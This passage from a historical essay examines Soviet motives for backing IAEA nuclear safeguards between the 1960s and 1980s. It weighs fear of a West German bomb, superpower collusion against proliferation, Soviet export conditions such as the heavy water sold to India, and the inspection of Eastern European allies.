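Moscow also feared that West Germany would get a share in American nuclear weapons without making any of its own. In 1960 the United States proposed a Multilateral Force of nuclear missiles owned jointly by NATO members. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships, each with eight Polaris missiles and a crew from several countries. West Germany was the keenest European supporter and would have paid a large part of the cost. The missiles could have been fired only with American consent. Supporters in Washington hoped that a share in the force would make West Germany less likely to want its own bomb, but Soviet diplomats saw the force itself as a way of spreading nuclear weapons.

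Gromyko put the Soviet case to Rusk in New York on 22 September 1966. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has a secret Soviet account of their talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966). Gromyko said it made no essential difference whether a ship with nuclear weapons had an all-German crew or one that also included Americans and Britons, because West Germany would gain access to the weapons either way. Rusk held that only a transfer of the weapons, or of control over them, would count as proliferation. He half-jokingly replied that Washington could not make the Soviet Union the sixteenth member of NATO, with a veto.

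Rusk then asked the Soviet side to leave his next remark out of the record, but it was kept in. He said the United States had purely American reasons never to let West Germany use nuclear weapons. Two days later he added that the British, French, Belgians, Dutch and Greeks had their own memories of the war and would oppose giving such weapons to West Germany even if Moscow said nothing.

Gromyko still had some reason to worry. On 2 October the United States agreed to co-sponsor a Soviet resolution at the General Assembly, and he took this as a sign that it was ready to abandon the Multilateral Force. That same weekend President Johnson discussed the treaty with his advisers at Camp David. Timerbaev reproduces the president's instructions as one adviser, Eugene Rostow, later recalled them. Johnson ruled out any transfer of nuclear weapons but wanted to keep open the possibility of a future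 joint NATO arrangement.

The concern remained after the plan for the ships ended. On 17 January 1967 Yuli Vorontsov, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Washington, invited George Bunn, the chief lawyer of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), to lunch. According to the memorandum of their conversation, ACDA's *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Other Arms Control Matters* (1967), Vorontsov was obviously worried by newspaper reports that West Germany wanted a part in a future European nuclear force.

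IAEA inspectors could not have acted on any of these plans, because missiles on a NATO ship would have been outside their authority. The treaty deals with shared weapons in Articles I and II, which forbid the nuclear powers from handing over nuclear weapons and other states from accepting them. Soviet complaints about the Multilateral Force are therefore strong evidence that Moscow wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, but weak evidence that it wanted inspectors in the country.

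There may still be an indirect connection. In December 1966 the negotiators reached provisional agreement on Articles I and II. If those articles held, West Germany could obtain a bomb only by making one, which inspectors could help to detect. Moscow would have had reason to care more about inspection as the danger of shared weapons receded.

### Fear and tactics

Euratom inspectors were already working in West Germany when Moscow demanded IAEA inspections there. They had almost the same rights as IAEA inspectors, and the fissile material in Euratom's member states legally belonged to the community. France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which Germany had occupied in the war, also had reason to watch it closely. Anyone who trusted these arrangements would have seen little need to add IAEA inspectors.

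The Soviet charge that Euratom safeguards amounted to self-inspection had a practical basis, however. The Soviet Union had a seat on the IAEA's Board but none in Euratom, so without the IAEA it would have had to rely on its opponents to report a diversion of nuclear material by one of their allies.

West Germany's attitude to the treaty was also less hostile than Soviet diplomats made out. *German Views on Non-Proliferation* (Thomson, 1966), a report to London, records what Diehl, the head of West Germany's planning staff, told a British colleague in October 1966. Diehl said Bonn would accept a non-proliferation treaty if East Germany's signature were handled satisfactorily, since Bonn did not recognise East Germany as a state, and if the treaty allowed joint nuclear defence. He added that Bonn would, as a sacrifice, sign without progress towards German reunification. In December Willy Brandt,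 the new foreign minister, told the American ambassador that Germany did not want to possess nuclear weapons. These assurances might have calmed a government that feared only a national West German bomb, but Gromyko was trying to prevent joint nuclear defence, so Diehl's second condition would have confirmed Soviet suspicions.

Some observers have doubted that Moscow really feared a West German bomb. In their view, the prospect of one was useful to Moscow because other Western Europeans feared it too and might turn against Bonn or Washington. This interpretation dates back to the first Soviet statements. The day after Gromyko's 1957 memorandum, the Moscow correspondent of an Italian newspaper described it as an attempt to wreck Western European unity. Roberti (1957), in *Diversionary manoeuvre by Moscow against European unification*, pointed out that the memorandum played on an old French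 weakness and, for the first time, on Italy's economic troubles.

The text largely supports his view. Gromyko spent much of it attacking the Common Market, which the same six countries were founding. He warned the French that West German monopolies would dominate their economy, and the Italians that their unemployed would get the worst jobs abroad. These arguments have nothing to do with plutonium. France rejected the criticism in a formal reply on 29 April (CVCE, *Réponse française à la déclaration de Moscou*, 1957). The Dutch government replied a few days later, denying that the two communities were instruments of division and aggression, according to a press report, *Netherlands' Reply To Soviet Plan*.

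Yet Moscow could believe in a danger and still exploit it. Todykov (2023) argues in *Soviet Response to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)* that Soviet criticism of the West German and French nuclear programmes was at least partly objective, not just ideological. France, Italy and West Germany began talks on joint weapons in the same year as Gromyko's memorandum, so his warning was not absurd, even though the three governments did not need Euratom for that.

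The CIA's *Strains in Soviet-East German Relations* (1967) describes a comparative improvement in Soviet relations with Bonn after the Cuban missile crisis, which alarmed the East Germans because they thought Moscow might sacrifice them to a deal with Bonn. The Soviet Union voted for safeguards during this period, in June 1963, so a sudden rise in fear of West Germany is not an obvious explanation for the vote. But Washington and its allies were discussing the Multilateral Force that spring, and Moscow could have sought better relations with Bonn while trying to limit West Germany's nuclear options.

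Soviet conduct in the treaty talks gives better evidence of what Moscow wanted. In the autumn of 1966 Gromyko demanded an explicit ban on transferring nuclear weapons to military alliances. Foster, negotiating for the United States, found the substance acceptable but said that so open a ban on the Multilateral Force would add to the grievances of America's allies. Moscow then accepted a milder text that forbade transfers "to any recipient whatsoever" and mentioned no alliance. Had it mainly wanted to divide NATO, it would have had reason to insist on the explicit ban. Gromyko recommended the change because he thought the new wording closed every route for such transfers, and the Soviet government agreed on 10 November. Seaborg observed that the text ruled out the Multilateral Force while sparing West German feelings.

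Moscow was also realistic about remote dangers. American officials said that the treaty would allow a future European federation to inherit British or French nuclear weapons. The Soviet delegation replied in May 1967 that this interpretation did not bind it, but did not pursue the matter. According to Timerbaev, Moscow considered such a federation unrealistic because Britain and France were determined to keep their own nuclear forces. If the Soviet government had been using the German threat only for propaganda, it would have had good reason to make more of the possible federation.

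Soviet diplomats also used the issue against West Germany. In August 1967 Moscow told Roshchin to submit the draft treaty with Article III left blank and to blame the delay on the treaty's opponents, above all West Germany. The accusation was politically useful, but it was also largely true, because West Germany was resisting the inspection article. On balance, the negotiating record suggests that Moscow seriously wanted to deny West Germany nuclear weapons and took political advantage of the dispute when it could. There is much weaker evidence that this aim led Moscow to start supporting safeguards in 1963.

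The records that Soviet officials wrote for each other before the vote are the most likely to settle that question. They would include the Politburo's papers on safeguards, the instructions to Emelyanov in Vienna, and any estimates by Soviet intelligence or nuclear specialists of how soon West Germany could build a bomb. Officials who feared a West German bomb would have asked how much plutonium the country could make, whether Euratom would notice if any went missing, and what IAEA inspectors could add. If they mainly wanted to split NATO, they would have written more about quarrels between Washington and Bonn and cared less about the quality of inspection.

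Some confidential records from later years are already public. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has part of a speech on the treaty that Gromyko gave to the Communist Party's Central Committee in April 1968. It also has a record of a conversation in which non-proliferation was one of two subjects that Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian leader, wanted to discuss with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader. Such records are less guarded than public statements, but they come too late to explain 1963, and in both cases Soviet leaders needed to persuade their listeners.

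Even if the Soviet fear of West Germany was genuine, it may not have been the only motive. In 1966 the Foreign Ministry gave the Central Committee a list, reproduced by Timerbaev, of ten countries that might soon begin making nuclear weapons. It marked West Germany as especially dangerous. The others were India, Canada, Italy, Japan, Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands, Israel and Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally. A top-secret CIA report (1968), which seems to reproduce a Soviet text, also puts West Germany first and then argues that the treaty must stop Japan, Israel, Italy and Canada as well.

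## The view that both superpowers wanted to keep other states from the bomb

The Soviet lists of possible nuclear powers began with West Germany but went on to countries such as India, Japan and Israel. Those other countries matter more in the main rival to the German explanation, which is that Moscow and Washington both wanted as few nuclear powers as possible and used the IAEA together to watch everyone else. In this view, West Germany was only the most urgent case. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* used this view as the historical basis for proposing that the United States, Russia and China cooperate again.

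If Moscow mainly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, it had reason to be lenient with friendly countries elsewhere, and to lose interest in safeguards once the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound West Germany, which signed in November 1969 and ratified in May 1975. If Moscow wanted to keep the bomb from every other state, we would expect it to have pressed friendly countries too, and to have continued after 1975.

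### The theory of collusion

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) set out the fullest version of this view in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Older theories describe the NPT either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on weaker states or as a grand bargain in which those states gave up the bomb in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither arrangement could work without the other.

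Their first step concerns the cost of enforcement. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs 2 units to stop one determined state, and that each superpower is willing to spend 5. If 50 states want the bomb, stopping them all would cost 100 units, ten times what the superpowers would pay together. But suppose 45 of the 50 would rather do without the bomb as long as their neighbours do too. Only five states then need coercion:

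5 × 2 = 10 units, or 5 for each superpower

The cartel is sustainable only because most states comply willingly. Those states comply only if they expect someone to stop the other five, since otherwise they would be at a disadvantage.

The second step explains why each superpower must restrain its own allies. A bomb in an ally's hands strengthens a superpower against its rival, but it also makes the ally harder to control. Suppose the gain in strength is 4 units, which the rival loses, and that if both superpowers arm an ally the gains cancel out. The result for one superpower then depends on how much control it loses:

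| What happens | If the loss of control is 1 | If the loss of control is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither superpower arms an ally | 0 | 0 |
| Only this superpower does | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Only its rival does | −4 | −4 |
| Both do | −1 | −3 |

In both columns, a superpower does better by arming its ally, whatever its rival does. But if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. They can avoid this only through an understanding that each will hold back as long as the other does. This understanding is easier to keep in the right-hand column, because a superpower that cheats gains 1 unit instead of 3, and each side loses 3 units instead of 1 if the understanding breaks down.

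These figures simplify a mathematical model, but they show what Coe and Vaynman think changed. Until well into the 1960s, they argue, each superpower expected to benefit if certain clients got the bomb. Then France and China became difficult allies after getting the bomb, and both superpowers concluded that they had underestimated how much control they would lose. According to Maddux and Macdonald in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews by historians and political scientists, Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' understanding collusion because they reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

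Inspection would help such an arrangement by showing willing states whether their neighbours were complying and by giving each superpower a check on the other's allies. Both superpowers sat on the IAEA's Board, so they would hear of any violation. Neither purpose required inspectors in the Soviet Union, which already had the bomb.

Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that the superpowers would begin to cooperate after trouble with a nuclear ally. Each would press its own clients to join the treaty, and the two would respond together to suspicious activity. Above all, neither would offer help or protection to a state that the other was trying to stop. Coe and Vaynman find support for these predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

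### The quarrel with China

In September 1957 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, and Quester notes that the United States did not yet favour one. The Chinese government said in a statement published in August 1963 that Moscow had promised China a sample atomic bomb and the data to make more a month after that proposal, and had broken the promise in June 1959. Moscow was evidently willing to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons in general while helping one ally to get them, which is how Coe and Vaynman describe the superpowers' early policy.

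Quester thinks Soviet leaders hoped nuclear aid would hold the alliance together, and perhaps leave them enough influence to veto a Chinese bomb. In 1958 a flat refusal would still have done them considerable harm. By 1960 the aid had ended, and in October 1964 China tested a bomb without Moscow's consent. Its core was uranium, although foreign specialists had expected plutonium. One theory was that the Soviet Union had supplied a uranium enrichment plant as well as reactors.

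Soviet leaders had good reason to conclude from this that an ally with a bomb might not remain an ally. It is less clear that they learned to value IAEA inspectors. Soviet specialists had worked inside the Chinese programme, so Moscow did not need the IAEA to find out what was happening there. But it had no hold on China that would survive a quarrel. Safeguards could give Moscow a hold of this kind on later customers, because a customer's obligations to the agency would continue even if it fell out with Moscow.

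The dates are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Soviet aid to China had stopped by 1960, yet Emelyanov was still attacking safeguards in September 1962. And if the superpowers saw advantages in arming some clients until well into the 1960s, the Soviet vote for safeguards in June 1963 came rather early. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, asks in Maddux and Macdonald's forum how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, such as the founding of the agency and the test-ban treaty.

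Quester suggests a more modest connection. While the alliance with China lasted, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have obliged Moscow to refuse its largest ally in public. Once the break became open in 1963, Moscow had nothing left to lose by doing so. If the same was true of safeguards, the break removed a reason to oppose them but did not give Moscow a reason to want them. This would at least explain why Soviet policy changed in 1963 and not in 1960.

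Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the forum, doubts that China mattered so much. He writes that for the Soviets "the main concern was Germany all along, not China", and that trouble in Asia made them keener to stabilise Europe. He thinks the decisive change was that the Soviet Union was gradually catching up with the United States in nuclear strength. Each could now destroy the other, so both wanted to settle the situation in Europe, and non-proliferation was partly a result of this. Fischer, in the 1987 article *Looking back*, also places the agreement on safeguards within a general easing of the Cold War, and says that American and Soviet views began to converge in 1963. But a gradual change in the balance of power cannot explain why this began in 1963 any better than the quarrel with China can.

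Moscow also limited its cooperation against China, its former ally. Quester reports that Moscow rejected American suggestions of joint military action to keep the Chinese from making nuclear weapons.

### Pressure on friends and strangers

From 1968 the Soviet Union put pressure on several countries that had little to do with Germany. In July 1968 it persuaded all the Arab states that received its aid, except Algeria, to sign the NPT. This was unpopular in Arab capitals because Israel had not signed. Moscow also publicly urged India and Japan to join. It rejected the claim of Brazil and others that nuclear explosives for mining or canal-building differed from bombs. It objected to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, partly because the treaty allowed such explosives.

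Quester uses these efforts to answer the common charge that the treaty required no sacrifice from Moscow because it had no intention of arming Hungary or Czechoslovakia. Moscow attracted resentment by promoting the treaty, which was unwelcome in Cairo, New Delhi and Havana. It could have done as France did, hoping that nuclear weapons would not spread while leaving others to take the blame for stopping them. This is a good argument that the Soviet Union wanted to stop their spread beyond Eastern Europe too, because a government does not usually annoy its friends just for appearances.

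Even so, the German explanation can account for some of this pressure, because every country that stayed out of the treaty gave Bonn an excuse to do the same. Balazs Szalontai, whose research in Hungarian archives Nuti cites in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, argues that this is why Moscow resented India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968. He quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

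The diplomat may have had a reason to exaggerate. Quester points out that by stressing Germany, Moscow could limit the damage to its relations with India, since the treaty then looked less like a Soviet attempt to disarm the Indians. The remark may therefore have stated the policy's main purpose, or it may have been a way to make a wider purpose easier to accept.

Cases after May 1975 are a better test, because West Germany had ratified the treaty by then. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, which confirmed the finding, and the two worked together to prevent a test, even though a South African bomb would have had no obvious effect on Germany. In *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (Orlov and Semenov, 2021), Aleksandr Kolbin's chapter calls this one of the most striking examples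 of their cooperation.

The same year, both governments pressed West Germany to revise a large nuclear deal with Brazil. The Soviet ambassador in Bonn, Valentin Falin, told the West Germans to take the American objections seriously. Moscow accepted the sale of power stations but opposed the sale of plants to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel. According to the Brazilian embassy's report, which Kolbin uses, Moscow also hoped to improve the prospects for a new agreement with Washington on strategic weapons. This case is weaker evidence than the South African one because West Germany was the seller, and Moscow might have objected to any growth in its nuclear industry.

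The Soviet press did not report the intervention in Bonn. Soviet officials did not want developing countries to see them as partners of the United States in keeping others from economic progress. They were similarly quiet about South Africa. This silence fits the prediction that the superpowers would hide their cooperation.

Moscow had fairly little to lose, however, by opposing a South African or Brazilian bomb, because neither country was its friend. American intelligence analysts wrote in a 1982 estimate, quoted in Orlov and Semenov's book, that non-proliferation caused trouble between the United States and nearly every country under discussion. They expected the Soviet Union to exploit this. To judge how far Moscow would go when its own interests suffered, one has to look at how it treated its customers.

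### Conditions on Soviet exports

In the 1950s Moscow relied on promises of peaceful use and the return of used fuel. Most of its nuclear exports were small research reactors, though Quester notes that those sent to China were larger. North Korea received a Soviet research reactor in the 1960s, and IAEA safeguards did not apply to the reactor until 1977.

The NPT changed the terms of nuclear trade. Article III forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved is under safeguards. Soviet officials specifically told Western specialists of Quester's generation that Cuba and Egypt would have to accept the IAEA if they wanted reactors. This was a significant demand on Cuba, because Fidel Castro had refused foreign inspection after the missile crisis of 1962. Cuba accepted safeguards on a Soviet-supplied power station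 in 1980, but it had not joined the treaty, so it did not have to open anything else to inspection. Libya ratified the treaty in 1975, and its comprehensive safeguards came into force in 1980, shortly before its Soviet-built research reactor started up.

Moscow also continued to take back used fuel, which removed the plutonium from the customer's territory. Inspectors can only report that plutonium is missing, so taking back the fuel was a stronger way to prevent a bomb than inspection. It also left the customer dependent on Soviet goodwill.

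The North Korean case shows how these motives mixed. On 12 December 1985 North Korea joined the NPT, probably under Soviet pressure that Washington had encouraged, and Moscow agreed to supply a power station under safeguards. The CIA, in an assessment that Orlov and Semenov reproduce, thought Moscow also wanted influence at China's expense. It suspected that Soviet controls, including the return of fuel, might restrain North Korea more than its membership of the treaty. These controls had little chance to do so, since the Soviet station was never completed and North Korea had its own reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement did not come into force until 1992, although the treaty allows only eighteen months.

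American officials in the 1970s nevertheless considered the Soviet Union a careful exporter. In 1974 the State Department knew of no kind of export on which Soviet policy was looser than American policy. That August the Soviet Union told the United States and other governments in diplomatic notes that it would require IAEA safeguards on a list of nuclear exports. The list, which included heavy water, came from the Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers working out how to apply Article III.

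India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 exposed the limits of this approach, because neither India nor France, an important supplier, had joined the treaty. In 1975 seven exporting countries, including France, West Germany and the Soviet Union, began private talks in London, and the group later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first guidelines, published in 1978, required only item-specific safeguards and a promise not to use the purchase in any explosive.

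Moscow wanted a stricter rule. On 3 February 1978 Morokhov, the Soviet delegate who had talked to Seaborg about West Germany in 1966, met Paul Warnke, the American arms control negotiator, in Geneva. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records that Morokhov asked for joint action to have the next suppliers' meeting adopt "full-scope safeguards", the usual term for comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply. The telegram is direct evidence of the Soviet position after the first guidelines, but not of what Soviet delegates had argued in London since 1975. William Potter, an American specialist, wrote in 1985 that Washington sometimes found Moscow more helpful than its own allies on export controls.

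The proposal also suited Soviet interests. Most of Moscow's customers had joined the NPT and already had to accept comprehensive safeguards, whereas West Germany and France sold to countries such as Brazil that had not joined. A common rule would have cost Western exporters more business than it cost the Soviet Union. The suppliers did not adopt one until 1992.

The same meeting shows how closely the two governments worked together in Vienna. Morokhov brought a written message saying that their missions there had jointly steered the IAEA's staff toward correct positions. He wanted both governments to support the same candidate, a Canadian, as the agency's next head of safeguards, and he complained about inspection in the Euratom countries.

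The superpowers did disagree about the civilian use of plutonium. In the later 1970s the United States tried to discourage its use as a fuel, but the Soviet Union supported reprocessing and breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn. Gloria Duffy, an American specialist on Soviet nuclear exports, noted that the Soviet government liked the idea of regional fuel centres as a compromise. It already reprocessed fuel for Eastern Europe, so it would hardly have had to change its own arrangements.

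### Heavy water for India

The largest lapse in Soviet export policy involved heavy water sold to India a few years after the promises of 1974. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. It cannot be made into a bomb, so safeguards follow the plutonium that a reactor produces with it. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, Canada stopped its nuclear supplies to India and the United States refused to sell it heavy water. In 1976 India bought 200 tonnes from the Soviet Union for Rajasthan II, a power reactor under construction. A reactor of that type produced about 700 megawatts of heat and could make about 210 kilograms of plutonium in 300 days, over three times as much as the larger reactor at Karlsruhe.

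American telegrams in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *India* (1976) describe the sale of heavy water to India. On 13 September India told the IAEA that the contract required safeguards and that the first shipment would arrive soon. The agency's staff drafted an agreement, cleared it with the Soviet mission and sent it to India on 27 October. On 5 November India reported that 40 tonnes had arrived, and the agency asked it to keep the heavy water in storage. By 3 December another 15 tonnes had come, so India had received more than a quarter of its order without a safeguards agreement.

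On 14 December, after a roundabout explanation, the Soviet ambassador in Vienna, Erofeev, confirmed to his American colleague that the heavy water had been delivered. He blamed the IAEA's staff for the delay and said that an agreement was days away. The Americans considered this disingenuous, since India had not yet begun to negotiate on the draft. They thought Moscow should have withheld the heavy water until the agreement was in force, which would have given India a reason to hurry.

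The Canadian ambassador in Moscow, Robert Ford, was angrier. He said he had raised the matter with Timerbaev, then a senior official in the Foreign Ministry, and received only "lies and evasions". Ford was not a neutral judge, because Moscow had just undercut his country's embargo. Still, his account is some reason for caution about Timerbaev's later history, which describes Soviet policy as consistent.

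The Soviet contract with India did require safeguards, but Moscow was at fault for delivering before they were in place. An Indian diplomat told the Americans that Soviet negotiators had cited the London guidelines and insisted on a ban on explosive use, and that India had resisted the clause but had no other supplier. The American embassy distrusted his account because it made Moscow look so responsible. American officials expected the reply that the United States had shipped fuel to Euratom countries before their agreement with the IAEA took effect. They planned to answer that the Euratom agreement was at least complete and approved.

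When Canada and the United States supplied India, the supplier, India and the IAEA all signed the safeguards agreement. India had insisted that these agreements be reciprocal, so that in certain circumstances inspectors could also visit American and Canadian plants. A Soviet official told the Americans that his country never signed such three-sided agreements. For the Soviet sale, India would therefore have to sign an agreement with the IAEA alone. The American mission concluded that Moscow wanted to avoid an Indian demand for inspection in the Soviet Union.

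India did so almost a year later. The terms, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 17 November 1977 Between the Agency*, covered the Soviet heavy water but left India's other plants uninspected. Less than three months later, Morokhov was asking Washington to support a rule that would have forbidden this sale.

The sale is hard to reconcile with the theory of collusion because Moscow helped a country that the United States was trying to punish. The earlier Soviet silence over India's 1974 nuclear test is equally hard to reconcile with it. Soviet diplomats had insisted for years that a peaceful nuclear explosive was no different from a bomb, but they did not criticise India for exploding one and calling it peaceful. According to a Hungarian Foreign Ministry paper from that year, the socialist countries did not want to condemn India and could not defend it without contradicting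 themselves. Szalontai, in Nuti's summary, gives two further reasons: a nuclear India could help to balance China, and West Germany had already accepted the NPT. West Germany did not complete its ratification until 1975, but its parliament had approved the treaty by May 1974.

Observers had expected India to be an exception. In 1972 Quester found that Soviet specialists were firm about Brazil and Israel but hesitated about India because it borders China. Potter thought it natural that Moscow would distinguish between a West German, an Iraqi, a Cuban and an Indian bomb. The theory of collusion allows for few such distinctions, and Nuti criticises it for not explaining why both superpowers opposed some nuclear programmes and tolerated others.

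The hesitation lasted into the 1980s. According to Hungarian diplomatic telegrams in Kolbin's chapter of Orlov and Semenov, Soviet officials in 1986 considered an Indian bomb "nearly inevitable" and feared that Pakistan, Israel and South Africa would then arm openly and that the West would blame Moscow. But a 1987 telegram reports a hope that Indian weapons would strengthen the socialist countries and ease the burden on the Soviet Union, which had to match four other nuclear powers by itself. These second-hand reports from the Hungarian embassy in New Delhi show that some Soviet officials still saw advantages in a friend with nuclear weapons thirty years after the promise to China, though they do not prove that the Soviet leadership wanted an Indian bomb.

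## The view that safeguards on its allies cost Moscow little and served bloc policy

The Warsaw Pact allies had much less freedom than India, a friend that Moscow could influence but not command. Soviet troops were based in East Germany, Poland and Hungary, and most of the allies relied on Soviet reactors and fuel. A more sceptical explanation of Soviet policy starts from that dependence. On this view, Moscow gave up little by letting the IAEA into Eastern Europe, because it already controlled the nuclear industry there. In return it gained an argument for inspecting West Germany and a way to raise the standing of East Germany, which most governments did not recognise.

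Quester answered the charge that the NPT required no sacrifice from Moscow by pointing to the resentment the treaty caused outside Eastern Europe. Judging the charge within Eastern Europe requires knowing the terms on which the allies accepted inspectors and whether they had their own reasons for accepting them.

### The offers of September 1966

On 22 September 1966 the Polish delegate, Billig, told the IAEA's General Conference that Poland would place its atomic installations under safeguards if West Germany did the same. According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, he linked the offer to two earlier Polish proposals. The Rapacki Plan of 1957 would have banned nuclear weapons from both German states, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the Gomułka Plan of 1963 would have frozen the number of such weapons there. Billig expected several other European states to follow Poland's example.

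The Czechoslovak delegate, Neumann, did so that afternoon. He offered all his country's atomic plants, including its power stations. But he said Czechoslovakia had to consider its own safety, so the offer held only if West Germany submitted its plants too.

East Germany could not speak at the conference because it was not a member of the IAEA. It sent a telegram instead, which Neumann's delegation passed on and which appears in the IAEA's *Note by the President* (1966). The East German government wanted both German states to accept the 1965 safeguards system "on the basis of sovereign equality", and would accept it if West Germany did. It said it needed IAEA membership to take part on an equal footing.

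Morokhov, speaking for the Soviet Union, welcomed the Polish and Czechoslovak offers and said the Western powers should reciprocate by placing the plants of NATO's non-nuclear members, particularly West Germany's, under IAEA safeguards. He also claimed that Euratom's safeguards were helping West Germany to create nuclear weapons. The reciprocity he proposed covered only the two superpowers' allies, not Soviet plants, although the United States had already opened some of its reactors and Britain had just agreed to let inspectors into its Bradwell power station.

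The West German delegate, Pretsch, replied that his country had renounced the production of atomic weapons in 1954 and that Euratom already inspected all its nuclear fuel and plants. The IAEA's record shows that he described the offers as a first step towards the kind of inspection West Germany had already accepted, and ignored the condition attached to them. He also said that West Germany would require IAEA safeguards on its exports outside the Euratom area if other suppliers did the same.

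The proposed exchange favoured the East. Pretsch counted 34 reactors in operation or under construction in West Germany. Poland planned to build its first nuclear power stations only after 1972, and Czechoslovakia was only planning its second. By Morokhov's count, the IAEA's system covered or would soon cover 54 reactors in 23 countries, so West Germany alone could have increased the agency's work by more than half.

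On 26 September Hungary and Bulgaria praised the offers but made none of their own. The IAEA's *Official Record of the One Hundred and Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1967) contains both speeches. Hungary was preparing to build a Soviet-type 800-megawatt power station, but its delegate did not offer to open it to inspection. He also thought the safeguards system was not yet adequate to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The Bulgarian delegate complained that the agency was paying for safeguards on trade between pairs of countries, which he thought the countries themselves should pay for. He reported that Bonn had called the question of inspecting its plants "unnecessary and inopportune", and took this as proof that West German leaders still wanted the bomb.

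Norway made a more generous suggestion at the same conference. Its delegate, Randers, who had led the working group on the 1965 system, proposed that states voluntarily place all their peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. He said Norway was considering doing so, and he did not make this conditional on what other countries did.

By comparison, the Eastern European offers look like a bargaining move. They committed nobody until Bonn agreed, and Bonn was unlikely to accept East Germany's terms, which required treating it as an equal state. The three governments had probably coordinated their positions. East Germany had sent its telegram two days before Billig and Neumann spoke, setting the same condition they announced, and Morokhov had a response ready the day they spoke. But if West Germany had accepted the Polish terms, Poland would have found it very awkward to keep inspectors out.

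### From conditional offers to agreements

The allies dropped the condition after the NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970. Between 27 April and 3 June, Poland, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia each told the IAEA they were ready to negotiate a safeguards agreement. The agency's *Agreements Provided for in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970) reprints the four declarations, none of which requires West German acceptance. Bulgaria sent only a short telegram. Czechoslovakia went furthest, accepting the agency's working draft as the basis for negotiation.

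Poland expressed concern that West Germany and other Euratom members were slow to ratify the treaty. It said that countries such as Poland would soon be under inspection while other signatories put off inspection of their own plants. It also asked the IAEA to apply the same principles to all parties. Hungary made a similar point less directly by calling the IAEA the only organisation able to apply the safeguards, which implied that Euratom was not.

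The four governments had little choice by then. They had ratified the treaty, and Article III required them to accept safeguards whatever West Germany did. It gave the original parties 180 days to begin negotiations and another eighteen months to bring an agreement into force, which meant about March 1972. Most of the allies kept close to this timetable:

| Party | Agreement in force |
|---|---|
| Bulgaria | February 1972 |
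| Czechoslovakia | March 1972 |
| East Germany | March 1972 |
| Hungary | March 1972 |
| Poland | October 1972 |
| Romania | October 1972 |
| Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons | February 1977 |

The Euratom states signed their agreement in April 1973 but ratified the NPT only in May 1975. Their eighteen-month deadline started then, so under the treaty's terms they were a few months late. In practice, Eastern Europe accepted comprehensive safeguards about five years before West Germany did.

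Moscow let its allies accept inspection before Bonn ratified, which suggests that their plants were not only a bargaining chip. If Moscow had wanted only to trade inspection in Poland for inspection in West Germany, it would have held Poland back until Bonn ratified. By not waiting, it gave up whatever leverage the exchange had given it. Moscow may have decided that its allies' example would be more useful than a threat, because Bonn could not say that the other side was avoiding inspection once the Eastern Europeans had accepted it. It is also possible that the allies' inspection was so small a burden on Moscow that it was not worth withholding.

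### Reactors, fuel and the limits of inspection

The second reason is plausible because the Soviet Union had built most of what the inspectors would see. Its standard export was the VVER-440, a light-water reactor that produced 440 megawatts of electricity. According to *Soviet Energy Technologies*, these reactors were running in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria by 1977, and Hungary and Poland had ordered or begun building them. The Soviet Union also had graphite power reactors but did not export them.

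Moscow supplied the enriched uranium fuel and usually took it back after use. The customer cooled the used fuel in a pool beside the reactor for about three years, a period later extended to five. The fuel then went to the Soviet Union by rail, and the customer got back neither the plutonium nor the waste. None of the allies had an industrial reprocessing plant, so they had no easy way to extract the plutonium while the fuel cooled.

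The amounts in the cooling pools were still large. A VVER-440 produces about 1,375 megawatts of heat. A light-water reactor makes roughly a quarter of a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, less than a reactor that runs on natural uranium, so a year with 300 days of operation yields:

1,375 megawatts × 300 days × 0.25 grams = about 103,000 grams, or 103 kilograms

After three years the pool would hold about 300 kilograms of plutonium. The fuel's long stay in the reactor would make the plutonium poorly suited to weapons, but there would be enough for dozens of bombs. Taking back the fuel therefore limited the danger without removing it. Safeguards on its allies gave Moscow a modest benefit, because inspectors could check that nobody had disturbed the pool while the fuel was cooling.

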